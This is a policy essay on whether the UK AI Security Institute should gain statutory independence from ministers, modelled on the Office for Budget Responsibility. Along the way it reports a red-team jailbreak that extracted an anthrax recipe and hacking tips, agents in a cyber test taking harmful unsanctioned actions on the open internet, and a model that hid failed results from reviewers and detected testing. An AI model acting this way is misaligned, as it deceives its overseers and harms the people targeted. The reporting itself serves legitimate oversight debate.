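# The Office for Budget Responsibility as a model for an independent UK AI testing body

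## What the AI Security Institute and the Office for Budget Responsibility do

The AI Security Institute is the UK government's unit for testing advanced AI models. Its researchers try to find out what a new model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and how well the developer's safeguards prevent it. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the UK's official forecaster of the economy and the public finances. Both give technical findings to politicians, who decide what to do about them. But the institute is part of a government department and answers to a minister, whereas the OBR is a separate body that exists under an Act of Parliament. The OBR's own committee signs off its forecasts, not the chancellor (the minister in charge of the Treasury). The OBR is therefore a natural example for anyone who wants AI testing to depend less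 on ministers.

The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, though it is still usually described as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It was a directorate, or division, of DSIT until 22 July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government announced that it was breaking up the department. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute goes to the Cabinet Office and DSIT's other work goes to several other departments. The institute's entry on the government's main website has been updated, but its own site had not been by late 2026. The site's front page still placed the institute in DSIT in October. So did the footer of the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026),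 dated 30 November and written by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

### What the institute does

The institute is best known for testing models before their developers release them, which is called pre-deployment testing. The government had two reasons for doing this itself. Most evaluations of the most capable models took place inside the companies that built them, as DSIT pointed out in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require very sensitive national security knowledge, which only governments have. DSIT wanted the first tests to assess whether a model helps people commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, what harm it might do to society through manipulation or bias, how well its safeguards work, and whether it could escape human control.

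*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) describes one such test. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's red team (staff who attack a system as an adversary would) needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the faults and reports back.

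Other tests measure what a model can do without restrictions. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public that April because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Few public bodies of any legal form work that fast, and redesigning the institute could easily slow it down.

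The institute also does research and publishes some of it. For example, it has measured how far open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) trail the best closed ones at cyber tasks. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months for two recent Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers and maintains Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They would like Inspect to become the industry standard, but they warn against turning the institute into a research funder, since its technical staff are its scarcest asset.

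The New York Times reported that the AI Security Institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, since nobody should publish a working method for getting an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot. But outsiders can't tell whether the institute is withholding a finding because it is dangerous or because it is awkward.

The institute's remaining job is to advise government, and this work has grown. It briefs ministers on where the technology is heading. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it has also been working with the National Cyber Security Centre since October 2026 on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

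The institute does not regulate. DSIT said at the start that it would not determine regulation, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. That is still the case, and the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company disagrees with the public assessment of a model's safety. So if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was therefore appealing to developers, not ordering them, when he told them in October not to release systems they could not control.

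The AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times. In October, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) gave a figure of over a hundred technical experts, which matches the institute's website and implies a somewhat larger total staff. The newspaper put the institute's government funding at £360 million, against about $10 million this year for its American counterpart. This comparison slightly overstates the British advantage, because the American figure covers one year and the British one appears to cover several. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives a larger figure of £500 million, which includes cyber defences and the protection of schools,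 hospitals and councils.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) describes as a "government start-up". It aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most capable models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned it into the AI Safety Institute at his AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

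Before the November 2023 change, the taskforce also had to find uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the UK's own AI capabilities. Markson reported that the new institute took only the safety research and evaluations, while the other work stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy. The government separated testing AI from promoting it, but kept both in one department under one secretary of state.

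The reorganisation of July 2026 also kept the institute together with responsibility for AI strategy and for AI adoption in the public sector, moving them all to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister. The government also created an AI Taskforce, which is largely different from the 2023 taskforce despite the shared name. It is part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the Cabinet Office asked it to drive overall AI strategy and realise AI's opportunities for growth. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

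The two units also share people. Until the end of September 2026 Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In the same announcement Narayan credited her with building up the institute and with establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. This means that one person can work on testing AI and promoting it at the same time, and that this is not treated as a problem under the present structure. It is not evidence that anyone has tried to influence a test result.

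### What the OBR does

Before 2010 the Treasury wrote the official forecasts and the chancellor signed them off. Chancellors have an interest in optimistic forecasts, because higher forecast growth raises forecast tax revenue. That gives them more room to spend or cut taxes without seeming to break the fiscal rules, the limits a government sets on its own borrowing and debt. The Treasury's forecasts were consistently over-optimistic, as the Institute for Government explains in *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, and a former member of the OBR's leading committee has called the body a guard against "politically motivated wishful thinking". The OBR now produces a forecast at least twice a year, looking at least five years ahead. With about 50 permanent staff, it also judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets, scrutinises what the government expects each tax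 measure to raise or cost, and reports on long-term risks to the public finances. A government has reason to accept this scrutiny because other people, including those who lend it money, have little reason to trust figures that a chancellor could have massaged. The government still sets its own targets and taxes, and the chancellor may even base policy on different assumptions, though everyone can then see the difference.

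AI testing resembles this case, but only loosely. A minister who is courting an AI company's investment, or who has just announced that the civil service will adopt its products, has reasons to prefer a mild finding or a late one. But anyone can check a forecast against what happened a few years later, which is how the Treasury's optimism came to light, and there is no such simple check for a test result on an AI model. The OBR also forecasts the finances of the government that created it, whereas the institute tests the products of private companies, most of them American. Independence from ministers does not by itself give the institute access to those companies.

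### Ministers, departments and Parliament

Some constitutional basics are necessary here, because "independent" in British government nearly always means independent of ministers, and seldom of Parliament.

A minister is a politician, almost always a member of one of the two Houses of Parliament, whom the prime minister puts in charge of an area of government. A department is an organisation of civil servants who advise ministers, carry out their policies and stay in post when the government changes. Parliament is separate from the government, even though ministers sit in it. It passes laws, questions ministers and approves spending. DSIT, for example, had to seek Parliament's approval for each of its spending totals. The institute's staff answer to a minister, who answers to Parliament for what the staff do.

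Much of the questioning falls to select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs or peers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has eleven MPs from three parties and examines the spending, administration and policy of the department of the same name. Committees take evidence and publish reports, and they can have strong investigative powers. For example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), can require documents and examine witnesses. Committees cannot give orders to departments, but they can make recommendations, which the government may accept or reject.

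Two episodes from the autumn of 2026 show how this works for the institute. In July the business committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI. Almost two months passed without confirmation, and the date the institute eventually offered fell in a parliamentary recess. On 7 September the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that this was no way for a public institution to treat Parliament (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He copied the letter to Narayan, who was the right person to involve because a minister can tell a directorate to find a date. The committee has examined the institute closely but formally shadows a different department from the one that houses it. This is a little odd, though it helps that Narayan holds posts in both departments.

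The other episode went much better. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The next day Burnham read passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He promised to publish the letter that afternoon, and did. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

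An agency more distant from government would probably not get that kind of hearing in a day. But the public saw the letter because the prime minister chose to release it, whereas the OBR lays its reports before Parliament whether or not the chancellor likes their findings.

No serious proposal would take the big choices about AI away from elected politicians. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which criticises the present arrangements, holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. A designer can remove a narrower set of decisions from ministers' control: which models are tested and how, what the body reports and when, who runs it, and perhaps how much money it has. Removing each of these has drawbacks. Narayan, quoted in Computer Weekly, described the institute's purpose as building "scientific capability inside government",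 and a body outside government would have to work to keep the access to secret information, the speed and the influence with the prime minister that come with being inside. The design therefore depends on which decisions about AI testing ministers should be unable to influence, and how much of these advantages it is worth giving up to keep ministers out.

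## What ministers control at present

Ministers could influence any of those decisions today. No Act of Parliament created the institute, so the government can take away any powers, board or money it has, and its staff have only the protection that all civil servants have. So far, ministers have mostly used this control to give the institute more money and more work.

### Existence and remit

The prime minister can decide how to divide the government into departments without a vote in Parliament. He could close the institute or merge it with something else as easily as he moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. Its reputation protects it, but only as long as prime ministers find the institute useful. It has already survived one change of governing party. Burnham told the Liaison Committee in November that the institute was "a global asset", and he credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative,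 with founding it, according to the transcript that Byrne published.

Ministers also decide what the institute works on, and they have used this power more visibly. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because other programmes in his department dealt with those. He had also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any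 source, open or closed.

Kyle's main reason was that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. That is a respectable reason for a small organisation to narrow its work. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he also said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, added that its focus had been on security from the start. This is hard to reconcile with DSIT's 2023 plans, which listed bias among the harms the institute would assess. One minister added bias to the remit and another removed it, and the institute's staff had no formal power to object to either decision.

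Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, welcomed signs that the renamed UK institute might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced one such partnership, an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth. A separate unit, Sovereign AI, had arranged the deal, but the same secretary of state was responsible for both the deal and the testing of Anthropic's models.

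Since then, there has been little sign that the institute has been lenient with companies. Its focus also changed less than its new name suggests. The AI Security Institute has published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which is closer to the 2023 worries about manipulation than to weapons or crime. Kyle told Onwurah that the government had to consider risks from the models as well as from people misusing them. Bias, however, is no longer part of the institute's focus. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that AI still posed serious risks of discrimination and that no single body coordinated its regulation. The committee did not blame the institute, but Kyle's other programmes had evidently not solved the problem.

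Elected ministers are entitled to decide which risks public money should be spent on, and even an independent body needs someone to set its remit, so it would be a stretch to call any of this interference. The worry is that a minister who wanted the institute to stop looking at an awkward subject could do it just as easily, with a speech and a letter.

The government can just as easily give the institute new work at once. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, about two weeks later. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation of their models. A body with duties fixed in law might first have had to check whether it was allowed to do this work.

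### Leadership

The institute's directors run part of a department, so ordinary civil service rules apply to them. By law, departments must recruit civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, with some exceptions, and ministers do not normally hire or dismiss them personally. The chair and vice-chair have less formal positions. No Act created their posts, so none sets out who fills them, for how long, or the grounds for removal.

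In practice the government simply announces an appointment. When the Cabinet Office made Jade Leung vice-chair in September 2026, it published tributes from Burnham and Narayan but mentioned no competition, fixed term or hearing before MPs.

Her other new post, as an adviser to the AI Taskforce, looks awkward beside this one, but the overlap was probably greater before September, because a chief technology officer is presumably much closer to individual test results than a vice-chair is. The Cabinet Office described the chief technology officer job and her work for the prime minister as full-time, and said she was stepping back from both because of personal circumstances. She is also taking up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. Her new combination of posts has some benefit, since a taskforce in charge of AI strategy needs someone who knows what the tests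 have found. A narrow rule could keep that benefit, for example that nobody who signs off test results may also hold a post promoting AI.

Legal independence would not be enough to prevent conflicts of interest. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research, has its own Act of Parliament. Yet its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair. A job with an AI company is a more serious conflict than a second post in government. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Narayan, Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it.

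### Money

Parliament approves a department's spending in a few large totals rather than voting on a sum for each directorate. Within a total, the department can usually move money between activities (known as virement), though it sometimes needs the Treasury's agreement, for instance when the Treasury has set money aside for a particular purpose. A minister unhappy with the institute could therefore cut its budget without a specific vote in Parliament, and MPs might learn of the cut only from the accounts or from former staff.

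The institute's funding has grown steadily so far. The government gave the original taskforce £100 million in 2023, and funding had reached £360 million by May 2026. The October Budget added £120 million, an increase of a third if the two figures cover similar periods.

The £120 million settlement is generous, but it is earmarked for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. In the same package, it gave another £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. It also announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

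The credits are nominally worth more than the institute's new money, and they come from two of the companies whose models it tests. Nobody has suggested that the companies asked for anything in return. Still, a chancellor who has just welcomed such a gift would not want the institute to report that a donor's model was dangerous, and that chancellor has a large say in the institute's next budget.

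### Contact with Parliament

Civil servants who appear before a select committee speak on behalf of their ministers. The government's guidance, known as the Osmotherly rules, lets ministers decide which official attends and discourages officials from disclosing their advice to ministers. Committees don't accept that the rules bind them, but the rules still affect what officials are willing to say.

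This is part of the background to the business committee's complaint of 7 September 2026 about the delay in arranging a meeting. Byrne told de Zoete that the meeting was central to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, and he asked for a reply by 15 September. The delay may have an innocent explanation, because the institute changed departments in late July and a week later was dealing with a serious incident in its own testing. Byrne did not accuse any minister of causing the delay. He got a much faster answer from the minister himself about AI regulation, when Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September to a letter Byrne had sent a week earlier.

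De Zoete gave evidence in public on 13 October. The programme for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists him on a panel with the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant) and a director general from the business department. Earlier that afternoon the committee had questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, partly about how they work with the institute. The next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), Byrne complained that senior officials had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when to act.

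The institute appeared before MPs five weeks after the complaint, perhaps because of it. The summer's delay did little harm by itself. But when MPs ask what the institute has found and whether the government is listening, they are questioning people who report to that government.

### Publication and the letter of November 2026

No law requires the institute to publish its findings or entitles it to publish them against a minister's wishes, and civil servants may not release official information without authority. If the institute and its minister disagreed about a report, the minister's decision would stand.

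In practice the AI Security Institute publishes a good deal, including facts that embarrass it. On 28 July 2026 its security team discovered that AI agents in a cyber test had taken harmful, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute published an account a week later in its *Incident Report*. An organisation that habitually hid bad news would probably have taken longer, particularly if it had just come under a new department and a new minister, as the institute had.

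The letter to Burnham of 29 November shows how the institute's findings reach the public. The directors were unsure whether companies' use of AI to build their next models would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Their measurements showed that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

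The directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it had begun, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. They also criticised OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model had hidden failed results from reviewers in the institute's evaluation, and that in 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested.

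All this supports the view that a unit inside government can state alarming findings plainly. De Zoete and Burnikell were writing to a prime minister who wants AI to drive growth, and they criticised OpenAI's model just before he was due to speak to the company's chief executive. They were careful about uncertainty but still stated their conclusion clearly. A legally independent body would probably not have put it more strongly.

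The letter's release is less reassuring. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, and the letter arrived the next day. On Monday he used the letter before the Liaison Committee to launch his campaign for an international agreement. His office published its press release at 15:14 that afternoon and de Zoete and Burnikell's letter at 15:24. The institute then posted the letter on its own site.

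The timing suggests that the directors knew what the letter was for, though there is no evidence that Downing Street influenced the wording. The letter helped Burnham make his case, so its release is weak evidence that a letter undermining his case would also be released. If the directors had written instead that a chatbot the government had just bought for the civil service was unsafe, Burnham could have kept the letter to himself, and they would have had no right to publish it.

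After his first quotation from the letter, Burnham said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed these words to the institute in a report published by The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment. The confusion did little harm because anyone could check the letter that afternoon. If Burnham had quoted from the letter without releasing it, his comment would have been much harder to separate from the institute's finding.

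### Interference and exposure to it

There is no documented case of a finding being suppressed, or of a minister changing a test result, delaying one for political reasons, or steering the institute away from a particular company's model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, and ministers' control over the institute is not one of them. The committee is more concerned about the institute's lack of legal power over developers. Khlaaf's 2025 statement warned about what might happen but did not allege that it had.

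This offers some reassurance. Byrne's committee has questioned the institute in public and is willing to quarrel with the government, so a flagrant case would have had a fair chance of coming out. But the institute does not have to list the tests it has run, so outsiders would not know if it shelved a finding. Influence can also be subtler, since staff who know what their minister hopes for may choose a safer subject or softer wording without being asked, and this would be very hard to prove or rule out.

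The case for more independence must therefore rest partly on what a future minister might do, which is speculative, and partly on whether others trust the institute now, rather than on past abuse. That trust has become more important since Burnham offered the institute's services to other countries and called for independent experts to check on developers. The institute is independent of the companies it tests, though it depends on their cooperation, but it is not independent of the British government, which makes deals with some of those companies and invests in others. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on the institute's findings may reasonably care about that, even if no British minister has ever interfered with a result.

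## Choosing a legal form

Turning the institute into a different kind of public body would do less to free it from ministers' control than people tend to assume. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies*, a 2018 guide for departments, quotes the Treasury's rule that a body's need for independence does not determine its form. The rule adds that "independence is achieved by specifying how the ALB [arm's-length body] is to operate".

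The legal form still matters, because each form has defaults for who appoints the body's head, who funds it and who can close it. An Act of Parliament can change almost any of these defaults, but someone has to notice them and argue for the change.

### Five forms

A directorate is the easiest form to create and to close, since it has no legal existence apart from its department. The institute still works much like one. It also resembles an office or taskforce, which the Cabinet Office's 2016 companion guide, *Classification Of Public Bodies*, describes as a team of civil servants inside a department, sometimes with a chair from outside. A minister can set one up at will, and it usually lasts less than three years. The institute has already lasted more than three and a half years, counting from the original taskforce.

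An executive agency, such as the Met Office, is still legally part of a department, but it has its own chief executive, publishes its own accounts and works to specified targets. If the institute became an agency, a cut to its budget would appear in its own accounts. That would be a modest gain, but its minister would keep most of the control that ministers have now. Agencies are also meant to carry out a department's work rather than advise on policy, and the institute does a lot of advising.

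A non-departmental public body is outside its department, usually has its own legal identity and board, and employs its own staff. The research funder ARIA has this form, despite having "agency" in its full name. Ministers still have considerable influence over such bodies, because they normally appoint the chair and the other non-executive board members, set the broad strategy and provide the money. ARIA's 2022 Act also lets the secretary of state give it directions in the interests of national security.

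A non-ministerial department is a government department without a minister of its own. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, is one. It reports directly to Parliament and can criticise ministers in public. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, published a letter rebuking Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for misusing official statistics in a claim about how much money the UK would get back by leaving the European Union. Nobody in the institute could safely write such a letter about a minister's use of a test result.

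The Cabinet Office advises that non-ministerial departments are rarely the right choice. Parliament worries that they weaken accountability, and the form suits fairly large organisations. They can also be less independent than they look. The Institute for Government's *Select Committee report demonstrates need for reform* quotes the head of one such department as saying that "you have a minister and you are not a proper department".

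The remaining option is to leave a unit inside its department and protect its judgement by law. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, for example, is part of the Department for Transport, and its inspectors are civil servants. The transport secretary appoints the chief inspector and could cut the branch's budget. But under regulations that the UK inherited from the EU, the branch may not seek or take instructions from anybody when it conducts an investigation, and it must publish a final report.

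This is the most interesting precedent for the institute, because it protects the findings without the expense of a new organisation. It would need some adapting, because the public knows when an airliner has crashed and would notice if no report appeared, whereas the institute's tests are not public events. The institute would therefore need both the branch's freedom from instructions and a duty to disclose which tests it had run.

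The National Data Guardian, a single office-holder appointed by the health secretary, is a smaller version of the same idea. The guardian advises on the use of patients' health data in England. The post existed for about four years before an Act of 2018 gave it legal powers, including the power to issue guidance that health and care bodies must take into account. The guardian cannot punish anyone who ignores the guidance, because enforcement belongs to the Information Commissioner's Office. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) suggests the guardian as a model for the AI institute because the post is independent in law but has no regulatory powers.

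One person issuing guidance is very different from a large testing laboratory. But Parliament could create a statutory post inside the institute, such as a chief evaluator who signs off test results and whom ministers cannot instruct. The rest of the institute could then stay as it is.

The table gives the usual arrangements for each form, drawn mainly from the Cabinet Office's two guides. There are exceptions to nearly every cell.

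| Form | Who appoints the head | Who employs the staff | Who sets the budget | Who answers to Parliament | What it takes to abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | The department, under civil service rules | The department, as civil servants | The department, out of its own total | The minister | A decision by the minister or prime minister |
| Executive agency | The minister, through a civil service competition | The department, as civil servants | The department, out of its own total | The minister | A minister's decision, unless an Act created it |
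| Non-departmental public body | Ministers appoint the chair and have a say on the chief executive | The body itself, usually not as civil servants | The sponsor department, usually through a grant | The sponsor department's minister | An Act if an Act created it; otherwise a minister's decision |
| Non-ministerial department | The sponsoring minister usually appoints the board, often after a hearing before MPs | The body itself, as civil servants | Parliament votes it a separate sum, which the Treasury has agreed | Usually a sponsoring minister; a few report directly | An Act if an Act created it; otherwise the prime minister's decision |
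| Unit in a department with independence in law | The minister | Usually the department, as civil servants | Usually the department | The minister, who cannot direct its findings | A change to the law that protects it |

In all five rows, a minister or department plays a large part in choosing the head or providing the money, and usually both. Moving the institute from the top of the table towards the bottom would change who employs its staff and how hard it is to close. It would have much less effect on appointments and funding unless the Act specifically dealt with them.

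### Why "arm's-length" and "statutory" are different

A body is at arm's length if it is organisationally separate from its minister. It is statutory if its existence, duties or powers come from an Act of Parliament. Many bodies, such as ARIA and the UK Statistics Authority, are both, so people often use the terms interchangeably.

The government classifies the Met Office as an arm's-length body, but as an executive agency it has no separate legal identity. The British Council is a non-departmental public body under a royal charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch and the National Data Guardian have legal protection but are not arm's-length bodies by the Cabinet Office's definition. The institute is not an arm's-length body and has no legal protection.

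The difference between an executive agency and a statutory body is clearest when a government wants to abolish one. In March 2013 Theresa May, then home secretary, told MPs that she was abolishing the UK Border Agency, an executive agency, and it closed within about a week. Ministers announced in August 2010 that they would abolish the Audit Commission, a statutory body that oversaw the auditing of English councils, but they needed an Act of Parliament to do it, and the commission did not close until March 2015.

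The Audit Commission's statutory basis delayed its closure by more than four years but did not prevent it. Parliament put the Office of Tax Simplification, a small unit inside the Treasury, on a statutory footing in 2016, but Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced its closure in September 2022, and Parliament repealed its legislation the following year. A government with a majority can usually abolish a statutory body eventually, but it has to say so openly, find parliamentary time and defend the decision to MPs. That would deter a minister who simply wanted to avoid an awkward subject.

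Parliament can also adjust how strong the protection is. Under ARIA's Act, ministers would need a new Act to dissolve the agency before February 2032, ten years after the original was passed. From then on they can dissolve it by regulations, which is quicker. A similar rule seems sensible for AI testing. It would protect the body from the next minister or two, but make it easier to close later if the country needs a different kind of testing by the late 2030s, which is hard to predict in 2026.

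A statutory footing would also have been useful in July 2026, when the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. In *The Moving Ministry*, Kattel (2026) contrasts British prime ministers' freedom to reorganise departments with continental systems, where the law often fixes such arrangements and changing them can take years. Any legal duties attached to the institute, including badly drafted ones, would have moved with it, whoever its new minister was.

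None of the existing forms is designed for a body that must be independent of ministers but is not meant to be a department. The Institute for Government pointed this out in 2010, when MPs on the Treasury Committee were considering the new OBR. The committee wanted the OBR to be a non-ministerial department, so that Parliament would vote its money separately. The Institute for Government replied that such departments agree their funding with the Treasury through their parent department, which for the OBR was the Treasury itself.

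It proposed a new category instead, the "independent public interest body". Such a body would have a direct relationship with Parliament as well as with its department, which would protect it from ministers' interference. Sir Alan Budd, the OBR's outgoing chair, thought the category "rather a good place to put the OBR". The government never adopted the category, and the OBR became a non-departmental public body with extra protections in its Act.

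An AI testing body would fit the proposed category well, but it could be set up without it. Parliament could create an ordinary non-departmental public body and give a select committee a veto over who chairs it. The Treasury had already conceded such a veto for the OBR when the Institute for Government was writing. The disadvantage of this approach is that each protection has to be negotiated separately, usually with the department that would lose control.

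An AI testing body could also be placed entirely under Parliament, like the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. This would give it the most independence from ministers, but Parliament would be an odd place for staff who brief the prime minister and help the state respond to attacks.

### The three tests and the approval process

A department that wants a new arm's-length body must show that the proposed function passes at least one of three tests, which the government has used since 2010. The function passes the technical test if it needs external expertise. It passes the impartiality test if the body must carry it out, and be seen to carry it out, with "absolute political impartiality". It passes the facts test if facts or figures must be established independently of ministers to have integrity.

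These rules still apply. The Cabinet Office's guidance page for departments, *Public bodies*, still listed the 2016 and 2018 guides in November 2026. Turley (2026) said in *Arms Length Bodies*, a written answer she gave in March as a Cabinet Office minister, that the approval process had not changed since July 2024.

Even when a proposed body passes a test, the department must first consider the alternatives, because new bodies are officially a last resort. The alternatives include doing nothing, keeping the work in-house, giving it to an existing body, setting up an expert committee and creating a temporary body. The department then writes a business case with full costs. Once officials in the Cabinet Office and the Treasury are content, the responsible minister asks for formal approval from Cabinet Office ministers and from the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of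 public spending. The department may not announce the body, even in shadow form, until they agree. After approval, it negotiates a framework document and should normally publish the business case. The new body can expect its first review 18 to 24 months after it starts work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)*.

Now that the institute has moved to the Cabinet Office, the department would have to propose giving up one of its own units and then approve the proposal. The Treasury would be the only outside check, and it is mainly interested in cost. This probably makes approval easier if the prime minister wants the change and hopeless if he doesn't.

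A smaller rule, on location, could cause more trouble. The 2018 guide requires new bodies to be at least 60 miles from central London unless they have an "unequivocal business need" to be there. The institute would have to argue for an exemption, but it would have a strong case because it is based in London and competes with AI companies for a small pool of researchers.

The process covers executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments. A legally protected unit within a department is none of these, so a government could follow the Air Accidents Investigation Branch model without applying to create a new body, though it would still need legislation.

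The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) criticises the three tests as too narrow for a modern state. It acknowledges that they are influential, because existing bodies must also keep showing that they pass at least one. AI testing needs unusual expertise, but a government department has managed to recruit that expertise and keep much of it. The technical test therefore allows a new body but gives little reason to create one. The argument for a new body has to rest on the other two tests, which concern impartiality and establishing facts.

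### Government policy on public bodies

Anyone proposing a new body in late 2026 is arguing against the direction of policy. In April 2025 the government began reviewing every arm's-length body, intending to close it, merge it or take it back into a department unless its separate existence could be justified. It expected to bring bodies with large policy functions back under ministers, as Local Government Lawyer's *Government to review every quango “to see if its existence is justified”* reported. ("Quango" is the usual, and usually hostile, word for such bodies.)

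Burnham's cabinet took a similar approach in July 2026, when it agreed to consider whether each body's responsibilities should go to local leaders or to departments, and to cut duplicate policy, communications and strategy teams (Dunton, 2026, *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says*). In November Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, told business leaders that earlier governments had outsourced accountability to unelected bodies, so that politicians "could point somewhere else when things went wrong" (Haigh, 2026, *CBI Keynote Speech*). She wants to ask which of each body's functions ministers should devolve, dissolve or hand to departments. Natural England, the Environment Agency and two water regulators are among the bodies under review (McKeon and Montague, 2026, *Nature quango facing extinction*).

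Governments that dislike public bodies in general still tend to create new ones, and a prime minister who wants one can evidently get it set up. Turley (2026) stated in an earlier answer, also called *Arms Length Bodies*, that ministers had announced ten between July 2024 and February 2026. Evans (2026), in *The blob*, counts at least 15 that the government has set up since 2024, including the Independent Football Regulator and Great British Energy. According to the Cabinet Office, the reorganisation that moved the institute in July also created an arm's-length agency to run services such as civil service pensions and security vetting.

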